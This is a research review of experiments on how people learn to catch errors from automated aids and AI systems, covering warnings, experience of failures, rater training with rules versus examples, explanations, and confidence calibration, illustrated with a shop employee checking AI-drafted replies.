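| Share who overlooked the fault | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The warning alone did not prepare most people for the first missed alarm. By the second, they had experienced a failure themselves and did almost as well as the other group. People can evidently learn this on the job, but they would mishandle at least one of the shop's messages first.

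The group that had experienced missed alarms also looked at more readings when nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14. This makes it less likely that they noticed the first missed alarm by luck.

The percentages for that alarm correspond to 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11, so two of the 23 seem to be missing from the count. With so few people, the true difference could be from about 19 to 81 percentage points.

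Both groups received the warning, so the experiment shows what experience adds to a warning, not what a warning achieves by itself. The students had to spot the missed faults while they were busy with other tasks, and then learned how they had done. Reading about a missed alarm might have had a weaker effect. Among training methods for AI reviewers, the most similar are lessons in which people answer a question before learning that the AI would have got it wrong.

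### Protection against one kind of failure

The wrong diagnosis at the end of the test fooled 74% of the students, with almost no difference between the groups. For earlier diagnoses, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify them. Experiencing missed alarms had made people watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm, but it hadn't made them more careful about its diagnoses.

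With 23 people and a single wrong diagnosis, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) found the reverse pattern. People who experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at more readings when there was no alarm.

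| Failure experienced in training | Watching the system when there is no alarm | Checking a diagnosis before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Increased | No reliable change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No reliable change | Increased |

In these experiments, experiencing a failure protected people only against that kind of failure. The 2006 finding about watching the system came from an exploratory analysis, but the 2008 experiment was designed to test the same idea. In contrast, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of a system spread to others.

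Distrusting only one function can be sensible, because an aid that misses alarms may still diagnose faults well, and checking everything takes time. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include a failure of every function. This is manageable for an aid with two functions, but a system that writes replies can get the postage, deadline, product or customer's name wrong, and a trainer can't stage every possible mistake.

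Protection might carry over more easily between errors of the last sort, because the employee can catch both a wrong deadline and wrong postage by comparing the draft with the returns policy. Noticing a silent fault and verifying a diagnosis, by contrast, require different habits. The Berlin experiments did not test this possibility because they compared failures of different functions.

### How the effect of a failure changes with time

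In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied what happens when an aid works well again after a failure. They trained 88 engineering students, who all had to pass a test of finding and managing faults by themselves. They then warned all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, which made four groups of 22 students.

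| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| Earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

A single early failure seems to have made people much less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the comparison is based on 11 mistakes and an exact test gives a p-value of about .05. The number of correct diagnoses made no reliable difference. The rise from zero to two mistakes in the groups with an early failure might mean the failure's effect was beginning to fade, but it could easily be chance.

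Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one failure. But checking stayed high throughout the two hours. People who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. If this holds in the shop, an employee who says she trusts the system again may still be checking its drafts carefully.

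The participants spent only two hours in a laboratory and knew that researchers were studying them. The experiment can't show whether one bad draft in January would still make the employee careful in June.

### Checking without noticing

Looking at the right information did not always prevent a mistake. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had missed at least one reading they needed, but five had looked at them all. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned these five immediately afterwards, four could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

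In the 2008 experiment, about 20% of the people fooled by the wrong diagnosis had also opened every reading they needed. So a shop that records whether its employee opened the returns policy would not know whether she compared it with the draft. Asking her to type in who pays the postage might be a better check, because she would have to take in the answer.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who worked on all of these experiments, concludes that automation bias, the tendency behind both omission and commission errors, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the Berlin results, because training can reduce errors without eliminating them. Even after experiencing a failure, 18.2% of people overlooked a missed alarm and 4.5% followed a wrong diagnosis.

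According to the review, people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The employee may therefore miss more errors if she also has to answer the phone.

### Why people discount rare errors

Research on gambling offers one explanation for why a warning becomes less effective. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) had people choose between options such as losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Some people read the odds, and most of them took the certain loss. Others learned about the options by pressing buttons that each produced a sample outcome, and most of them took the gamble.

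This difference is called the description–experience gap. People who learn from samples tend to give rare events too little weight, while people who read a description tend to give them too much.

Small samples account for part of the gap. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. But Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) still found a gap when they gave people samples that matched the true odds.

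At the shop, if 1% of drafts are wrong, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 drafts the employee reviews contain no errors, and a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none. If she approves some wrong drafts without noticing, she will think the error rate is even lower, because she will take those drafts as further evidence that the system is reliable unless a customer complains.

Experience worked better than a warning in Berlin, although the gap might seem to predict the opposite. Failures there were common, so the students did not learn from a representative sample of rare ones. The aid missed two of ten faults in one group's training and two of 14 in the test. The other group heard a warning that gave no odds, then saw the aid detect 19 faults in a row before its first miss. Until that miss, everything they saw suggested that they could ignore the warning.

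Examples of failures may help in the same way, by adding errors to a sample that would otherwise contain almost none. But if errors are much more common in training than at work, the employee may start out too suspicious and later relax too much. The shop could tell her the real error rate and occasionally add a known error to her queue. Neither the gambling nor the Berlin experiments tested this combination. The gambling experiments also gave people nothing to check, so they are only indirect evidence about catching errors.

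### Warnings that changed behaviour

Other experiments suggest that warnings have some value. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI that systematically made one kind of mistake advised them on 60 images. They then classified another 25 without the AI.

In the first of three experiments, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. Reading the error rate made people less likely to follow wrong advice than reading the accuracy rate did. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake after the advice stopped. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced this repetition.

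The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI. People who had the AI's advice and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning protected them only partly. The task also made it easy for a warning to work, because anyone who looked carefully at an image could see that the advice was wrong. Careful reading may not be enough to catch the error in a draft that promises free returns.

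*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied people who chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the system's recommendations more, but reminding people of their responsibility for the decision did not have this effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This does not establish that the warning improved the choices, because people who are good at choosing applicants may check more anyway.

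### Arguments for both answers

People who know that an AI can be wrong may still look mainly for signs that it is right. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to counter it in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Each person chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone learned beforehand that the model was usually right but not always. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

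The only intervention was having half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. It did not teach people where the model fails or show them past failures.

The arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on the others. But the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall. Reading both sides may help people catch errors, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

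People in the two groups together correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a hit rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This overstates how well they caught errors, because the model had switched to the right answer during the chat in 20 of the 72 cases.

### When research strengthens a wrong belief

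In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each person answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions written by the model to guide their research.

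These questions did not help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer when the model was wrong.

After doing their research, people in both groups became more confident, on average, in the model's wrong answers. They moved further towards the model when it was right, so the research had some value. But when people found nothing against the model's answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct. One participant wrote that there was no information that "specifically disputed" the answer. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among people who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

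Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and were right 73% of the time. They were too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Still, the people who saw the model's answers and spent 20 minutes checking each question were not noticeably more accurate than these ten or the model itself.

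## Studies of people who judge work against a written standard

Examiners, managers and content moderators judge other people's work, usually against a written standard such as a marking scheme or a law. The standard describes correct work, so someone who knows it well could catch kinds of errors nobody has warned them about. Workplace psychologists have spent decades teaching people to apply these standards, mainly so that managers would rate their staff more accurately.

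### Frame-of-reference training

The preferred method for training raters is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. It uses both rules and examples to try to give all raters the same idea of what poor, average and good work looks like. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined four studies in which 471 students rated managers on video. The training took about 45 minutes.

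| Step | In the experiments | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Define the qualities | The trainer read out definitions of five qualities, such as leadership and decisiveness. | "Accurate" means that every statement about deadlines and postage matches the returns policy. |
| Show each level | The trainer discussed behaviour that would earn higher or lower scores. | The trainer shows an accurate reply, one that omits who pays the postage, and one that wrongly promises free returns. |
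| Practise | Students scored a manager in a practice video. | The employee scores several unmarked drafts. |
| Give feedback | The group discussed its scores, and the trainer explained what the manager should have received and why. | The trainer gives the right score for each draft and points to the words that decide it. |

The comparison group also heard the definitions and saw the rating form, but then watched a general video about assessing performance. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding the other three steps to the definitions.

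Both groups then scored two new managers, one weak and one strong. The groups' average scores differed for the weak manager but hardly at all for the strong one, so Gorman and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps people recognise poor performance. However, individual errors can cancel out in an average. The published averages and spreads also show how far a typical student's scores were from the experts', on a scale from 1 to 5.

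| | Trained | Definitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score, weak manager | 2.67 | 2.94 |
| Average overall score, strong manager | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Typical distance from experts, weak manager | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Typical distance from experts, strong manager | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The distances are root mean squares across the five qualities, with an expert score printed as 73.7 taken to be a misprint for 3.7. By this measure, trained students' scores were closer to the experts' for both managers. But with only two managers, something else about them, such as their age or looks, could have affected the scores. The comparison group also had no practice video, which might explain part of the difference.

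### How large the benefit is

Two meta-analyses have estimated the effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found an advantage of 0.83 standard deviations, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found 0.50. Both results are reported in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). The average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second. The second is probably more reliable because it draws on more than four times as many studies.

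"Accuracy" has several meanings in this research. Suppose experts score three drafts 2, 3 and 4. A grader who gives them 3, 4 and 5 is too generous but ranks them correctly, while one who gives each a 3 has the right average but doesn't distinguish between them. Roch and colleagues found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores across the people being rated. Like d′, that measure isn't affected by general strictness, so the training seems to do more than make people stricter.

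Teaching raters about common rating mistakes is less promising. A typical lesson warns them about leniency, or about letting one good quality raise every other score. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that such lessons reduce these mistakes but can make ratings less accurate. This is likely because raters adopt a new habit of answering, as Silverhart (1987) describes in *Factors Affecting the Efficacy of Rater Training*. Someone who has learned to avoid leniency can lower every score, including those for good work.

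### Definitions, examples, practice and feedback

Since the training combines rules with examples, its success doesn't show which of them matters. Several researchers have tried to separate its parts.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) found in *Rater training* that repeated practice made ratings more accurate, especially with feedback. Teaching raters about the standard made them agree more with each other, but no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* similarly found some evidence that feedback without a lecture improved certain kinds of accuracy.

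Other results conflict with this. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, also tested training separately from practice with feedback. In their experiment with 99 undergraduates, frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings on three measures, while up to three rounds of practice with feedback did not help. Researchers in the conflicting studies may have defined "training" and "practice" differently.

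In *A systematic evaluation of the components of frame-of-reference training*, Hartog (1991) taught 250 students to rate lecturers on video. Some got the whole programme, and others got a version without one or two of its parts, such as the discussion of the rating scale and its definitions, or the experts' feedback. Hartog attributes the training's best results to the experts' scores, their reasons for those scores and the group discussion. In some respects, though, the training made ratings less accurate. Only two classes received each version, so a difference between classes could look like an effect of the training.

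Silverhart tested whether people learn more from experts' scores, the reasons for those scores, or both. The training generally had no effect, but the experiment split 101 students among eight groups, which was too few to detect a modest effect. Some results suggested that this information helps more after people have made their own ratings than before. This would favour letting the employee judge a practice draft before she sees the answer.

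None of these experiments compared people who had only definitions with people who had only examples. In Hartog's experiment, everyone watched the practice videos, including the students who skipped the discussion of definitions. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues mention an earlier study by Pulakos in which people who learned only about the qualities they were rating gave more precise scores than untrained people. But that kind of lesson may also include examples. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article on training examiners in the health professions, describes such lessons as introducing raters to recognisable examples of each level.

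The evidence is somewhat better on whether people can learn a standard by reading it. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, studied 36 physical therapists who had never scored students in this kind of practical exam. Some attended two 90-minute online training sessions, and the others studied the rubric (a table of criteria and score levels) by themselves. The trained therapists' scores were closer to the correct ones, both after the training and at a later follow-up. Their training included a teacher and feedback as well as examples, so the examples may not explain the difference.

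*Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, similarly concluded that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some handlers. The researchers suggest discussing and showing examples of each level. Giving the shop's employee the returns policy to read will therefore probably not help much.

### Graders can agree and still be wrong

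Essay-marking programmes often use rubrics and sample answers together. New markers read the rubric and some essays scored by experts, then score practice essays and get feedback. They may also have to pass a test. On a six-point scale, for instance, a marker might have to match the expert score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and differ by more than one point on at most two. Markers trained this way have learned from both the rubric and the sample answers, so their results can't show which helped more.

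Researchers often assess graders by how much they agree with each other, but agreement alone cannot show that ratings are accurate. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026) makes this point in a review of how hospitals and other employers assess nurses. If two employees learn from the same outdated sample reply, both may wrongly approve free returns from Norway. In McCusker and Hauenstein's study, training improved agreement without a matching gain in accuracy.

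Stricter graders can also seem more accurate, just as reviewers who catch more errors may only have become warier. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026) summarises a study by Weitz and colleagues (2014), in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students examining a patient. Physicians who had attended a 90-minute workshop, with four practice videos and a discussion, were stricter than the others but not measurably more accurate.

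Even the scores treated as correct can be uncertain. Hartog had two groups of experts watch the same lectures, and each group agreed on its own scores. Sometimes both groups noticed the same behaviour, but one chose "slightly agree" and the other "slightly disagree" for the same positive statement about the lecturer. Hartog used the average of the two groups' scores as the correct score, so a student who gave the same score as one group could still be counted as less accurate.

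Researchers can avoid this problem when they have an objective measure of the work. Tsai, Wee and Koh (2019), in *Restructured frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy*, found that ratings were more strongly linked to people's objective performance after a restructured version of the training than after the usual one. The shop has an objective standard for postage because its returns policy determines who pays. To assess judgments about whether a reply is friendly enough, it can only check whether its employees agree with each other or with an experienced colleague.

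### Instructions for people who rate language models

The studies of managers, lecturers and students are only indirect evidence about how to write instructions for the people AI companies employ to rate the output of language models. A manager's leadership shows in many small actions over 15 minutes, while a model's answer may be clear, polite and complete but contain one false number. A rater who has learned to recognise good answers in general could still miss the error.

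A direct test would use four groups of raters. One would get written definitions, another scored sample answers, a third both, and the last neither. All four would need the same amount of practice and feedback, since those may matter more than either format. The raters would then judge a mix of answers with planted errors and similar-looking correct ones, so researchers could calculate both hit rates and false-alarm rates.

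### Choosing the law that a post breaks

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who applied a written standard with help from an AI system. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to explain why it is illegal. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany each looked through 12 social media posts, two of which broke German criminal law. They had to choose which legal provision each illegal post broke.

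A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw an ordinary explanation, in which the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other, where it made one of three kinds of error. The last column lists similar errors for the shop.

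| Error | What the AI favoured | Similar error in a draft reply |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A closely related but wrong provision, such as incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech | Quotes the return postage from Sweden to a customer in Norway |
| Overbroad | A related provision that was too broad, such as the law on insulting religions for a post that was hate speech | Says that customers abroad always pay return postage, although returns of faulty boots are free |
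| Out-of-scope | A legally irrelevant provision | Answers a question about returns with advice on boot sizes |

People who saw arguments for each option did much better when the AI was wrong.

| Chose the right provision | Ordinary explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy was not reliable, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful loss from the arguments. If we count choosing any other provision as flagging the AI's answer, the false-alarm rates were 13.3% with the ordinary explanation and 18.0% with the arguments. The hit rates were at least 46% and 74%, since some people may have rejected the AI's provision but picked another wrong one. The d′ values were therefore at least about 1.0 and 1.6, so the arguments did more than make people readier to disagree.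 When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 with the ordinary explanation.

### Why near misses did the most damage

Among people who saw the ordinary explanation, the odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high after an out-of-scope suggestion as after a near miss, and 2.7 times as high after an overbroad one. This is likely because people can reject an irrelevant law just by noticing what the post is about, but have to know what separates two similar laws to reject a near miss. For example, a post that urges readers to attack a minority could seem to fit both hate speech and incitement to crime.

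The arguments helped most with these harder errors. For near misses, they multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 28. Combining the published odds ratios gives a factor of about 4 for overbroad errors and 0.8 for out-of-scope errors, where the AI's suggestion was irrelevant. Sekwenz and colleagues describe an advantage for all three kinds of error, but these figures show no sign of one for out-of-scope errors. All three estimates are imprecise because only about 100 people saw each kind of error, split between the two forms of help.

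When the AI was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision and played down the alternatives, but most people still chose correctly. This fits the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people who read an argument for each answer were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong.

However, the ordinary explanation also came with a provision already highlighted, while people who saw the arguments had to choose without a highlight. Part of the 28-point gap may come from removing the highlight, which would take much less work than writing arguments for every option. An experiment could test this by giving some people the short reason without the highlight. The accuracy analysis also compared only the two groups with AI help, so it doesn't show whether either did better than people working alone.

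People who chose the right law did not necessarily explain it well. Two trained coders rated the reasons people wrote in their reports, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups. Similarly, an employee who rejects the promise of free returns may still write the customer a poor explanation of why she has to pay.

The experiment didn't compare rules with examples. Legal provisions are rules, and the AI applied them to a particular post in its arguments, but nobody saw earlier posts that a court had judged. The researchers based their posts on German court cases, so they could show users one decided case of hate speech and one of incitement, then test whether this pair helps people reject a near miss as well as written arguments do.

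## Studies of confidence and felt understanding

A shop that asks an employee whether a rule or an example helped her may learn little about how many errors she catches. In the fake-review experiment by Lai and colleagues, people were more likely to call the guidelines useful than the random examples, but their accuracy did not reliably differ between the two.

Researchers who measure confidence may also be measuring quite different things.

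| Question to the employee | What she is rating | How the rating could rise without better detection |
|---|---|---|
| How far do you trust the system? | The AI | She sees several examples in which the system was right. |
| How sure are you that you judged this draft correctly? | Her own decision | An explanation repeats what she already believed. |
| How well do you understand when the system fails? | Her own understanding | She reads a short, clear rule. |

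These ratings can move in opposite directions. For example, an employee who learns that the system gets foreign postage wrong may trust it less and be more confident in her own decisions.

### Why people think they understand

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), people first rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

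People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. In two of the original studies, the drop was about 0.49 standard deviations. It was smaller for facts, stories and procedures, such as how to cook pasta. If this difference holds in the shop, the employee is more likely to overrate her understanding of how the system works than her knowledge of who pays the postage.

People seem to judge their knowledge partly by how easily something comes to mind. *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't*, a column from the American teachers' union AFT, names two misleading cues: familiarity with the material and partial access to it. An employee who has read the rule "check foreign postage" several times will find it familiar. She may also remember that it has an exception and feel that she knows the rule, even though she can't recall that the exception is for faulty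 goods.

A short rule is easy to read and repeat, so it may produce this feeling more readily than drafts that the employee has to compare. That would fit the better ratings that the guidelines received in the fake-review experiment, but it is an inference, because Rozenblit and Keil did not compare rules with examples.

The shop could ask her to explain the rule aloud before she starts work. But if she then rated her understanding lower, that would not prove she had found a gap in it. According to *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, recent evidence suggests that people may also lower their ratings after explaining something unrelated. Explaining can also make exceptions harder to learn, because it encourages people to look for broad patterns.

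### The same illusion with AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who used explanations of an AI's predictions. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the borrower's risk of missing a payment. Red or blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see what the AI predicted.

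The researchers supervised 40 participants by video, while another 107 worked alone online. Everyone wrote a description of how the AI behaved, then answered eight questions about what it would predict. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
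| After describing the AI in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learned something, but much less than they thought. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

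Writing a description reliably lowered ratings only in the supervised group, which spent an average of about 11 minutes on it, compared with about seven in the online group. The online group was also more confident in its test answers, though they were further from the AI's predictions. A quick request to "explain it in your own words" may therefore have little effect on an employee who is in a hurry.

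Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved people's real understanding. The online group's higher rating after seeing the explanations might also have come from the extra time spent with the predictions. The test measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how people can draw a faulty rule from single cases. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed another factor, such as gender, that also affected the estimate. Chromik and colleagues report that some found it hard to tell when to generalise from an unusual case. An employee who works out her own rule from a few drafts could likewise feel that she understands the system after noticing only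 part of the pattern.

Chatbots may strengthen the illusion. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster (Aslanov, 2025), reports that interacting with ChatGPT makes people overrate their ability to explain things even more than they already do. Earlier experiments found a similar effect when people searched the internet for explanations.

People may feel helped by explanations they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown it, 87% did not follow it. This was a harsh test, because the AI agreed with everyone's first answer on that case, so they had little reason to read on. But in 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Their accuracy at predicting which university students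 would drop out still rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards. Most apparently gained something from a glance, perhaps only from the suggestion itself.

### Lessons that feel worse but work better

Ease can also mislead people about how much they learned from a whole lesson. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Some students listened to a polished lecture, while others worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The students swapped methods for a second topic. After each class, the 149 students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test.

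Students who had worked on the problems scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to the smoothness of a good lecture, which students can mistake for their own understanding. Students who struggle with a problem notice what they don't know.

Both methods included principles and worked problems, so the experiment can't show which format is better. But it is a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys about training, as are the decimal lessons, which students enjoyed less but learned more from. An employee may prefer a rule like "foreign postage is often wrong" because reading it takes less effort than comparing a wrong draft with a correct one.

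Katherine Rawson, Ruthann Thomas and Larry Jacoby (2015) came closer to comparing examples with rules. They taught students the definitions of psychological concepts. Some students then studied examples of each concept, while others spent more time on the definitions. On a later test, students who had seen examples were better at naming the concept that a new example illustrated. This is evidence that adding examples to a rule helps people recognise new cases, but not that it helps them judge how much they have learned.

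Amanda Zamary, Rawson and John Dunlosky (2016) studied self-judgment more directly by asking students to invent examples of such concepts and rate their quality. The students' ratings were inaccurate, and feedback did not improve their accuracy. A trainer who asks the employee to make up a faulty draft should therefore check the draft rather than take her word that it fits the rule. But the students were judging examples they had made, not ones a teacher had given them. It is still unclear whether people know their own limits better after studying examples or definitions.

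### Confidence that rises after an explanation

People can become more confident in their own decisions even when an explanation doesn't make those decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to choose. Students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after the explanation, which was either text or a picture with the influential areas marked.

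| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence slightly but reliably (p = .010), without improving accuracy. When the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the student's first answer, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

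Confidence also affected whether people used the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, students who had been least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. This pattern helps only if people are more confident when they are right. An employee who is wrongly sure that returns from Norway are free will resist a correct draft as firmly as a wrong one.

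### When the best-rated aid was also the best

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ratings agreed with performance. Eighty students each answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong. Some students saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

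| | AI's answer only | AI's explanation | Expert's explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 5) | not reported | 4.40 | 3.85 | 3.26 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | not reported | 4.45 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

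Students who saw the AI's explanations gave higher ratings, accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but failed to correct more than half of its errors. They rejected 10.8% of its correct answers and at least 47.5% of its wrong ones. The second figure is a minimum because some students may have rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one. These rates give a d′ of at least 1.2.

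This is evidence against dismissing people's ratings altogether. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument because it sets out logical steps that a reader can check. The probabilities helped less because the AI often gave its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

But the ratings and performance may have agreed by chance. Students rated only three kinds of aid, so the best-rated one had a one-in-three chance of also being the most effective even if ratings were unrelated to performance. The order of the other two depended on the question. Students trusted the probabilities slightly more than the expert's explanations but were less accurate with them, though the differences in trust were not reliable. With 80 decisions in each group, the gap in recovery between the AI's explanation and the expert's (38 decisions versus 29) could also easily be chance.

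The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show that a student who felt she understood was more likely to catch an error than one who didn't. In the insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues found no link between individuals' ratings and their ability to predict the system. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that ratings did not predict how well people made decisions about food.

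Cohen and colleagues gave the visual puzzles to another 100 students, with more mixed results. Students who saw probabilities rated their understanding highest (4.21) and recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors. Those who saw written explanations rated their understanding almost as high (4.10) but recovered from only 16.2%. The differences in recovery between aids fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The probabilities and written explanations also came from different AI models, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

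### Measuring confidence and detection together

The shop could ask its employee to estimate the chance that each draft is wrong. She is well calibrated if her estimates match how often the drafts are wrong. For example, 20% of the drafts she gives a 20% chance of error should be wrong.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and flags those she thinks are more likely wrong than right. She then takes a course that makes her more confident but no better at telling wrong drafts from right ones, and checks another 100 similar drafts. Reviewer C, who approves everything, knows only that one draft in five is wrong.

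| Drafts | Actually wrong | Her estimate before the course | Her estimate after the course | Reviewer C's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 (5%) | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 13 (65%) | 65% | 95% | 20% |

She flags the 20 drafts in the bottom row before and after the course. Her hit rate is 65%, her false-alarm rate is 9% and her d′ is about 1.7 both times, so the course did not change her detection. Her average estimate after the course is 20.6%, very close to the true error rate, so comparing averages would not reveal her overconfidence. Reviewer C is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors, so calibration can't replace the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

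The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

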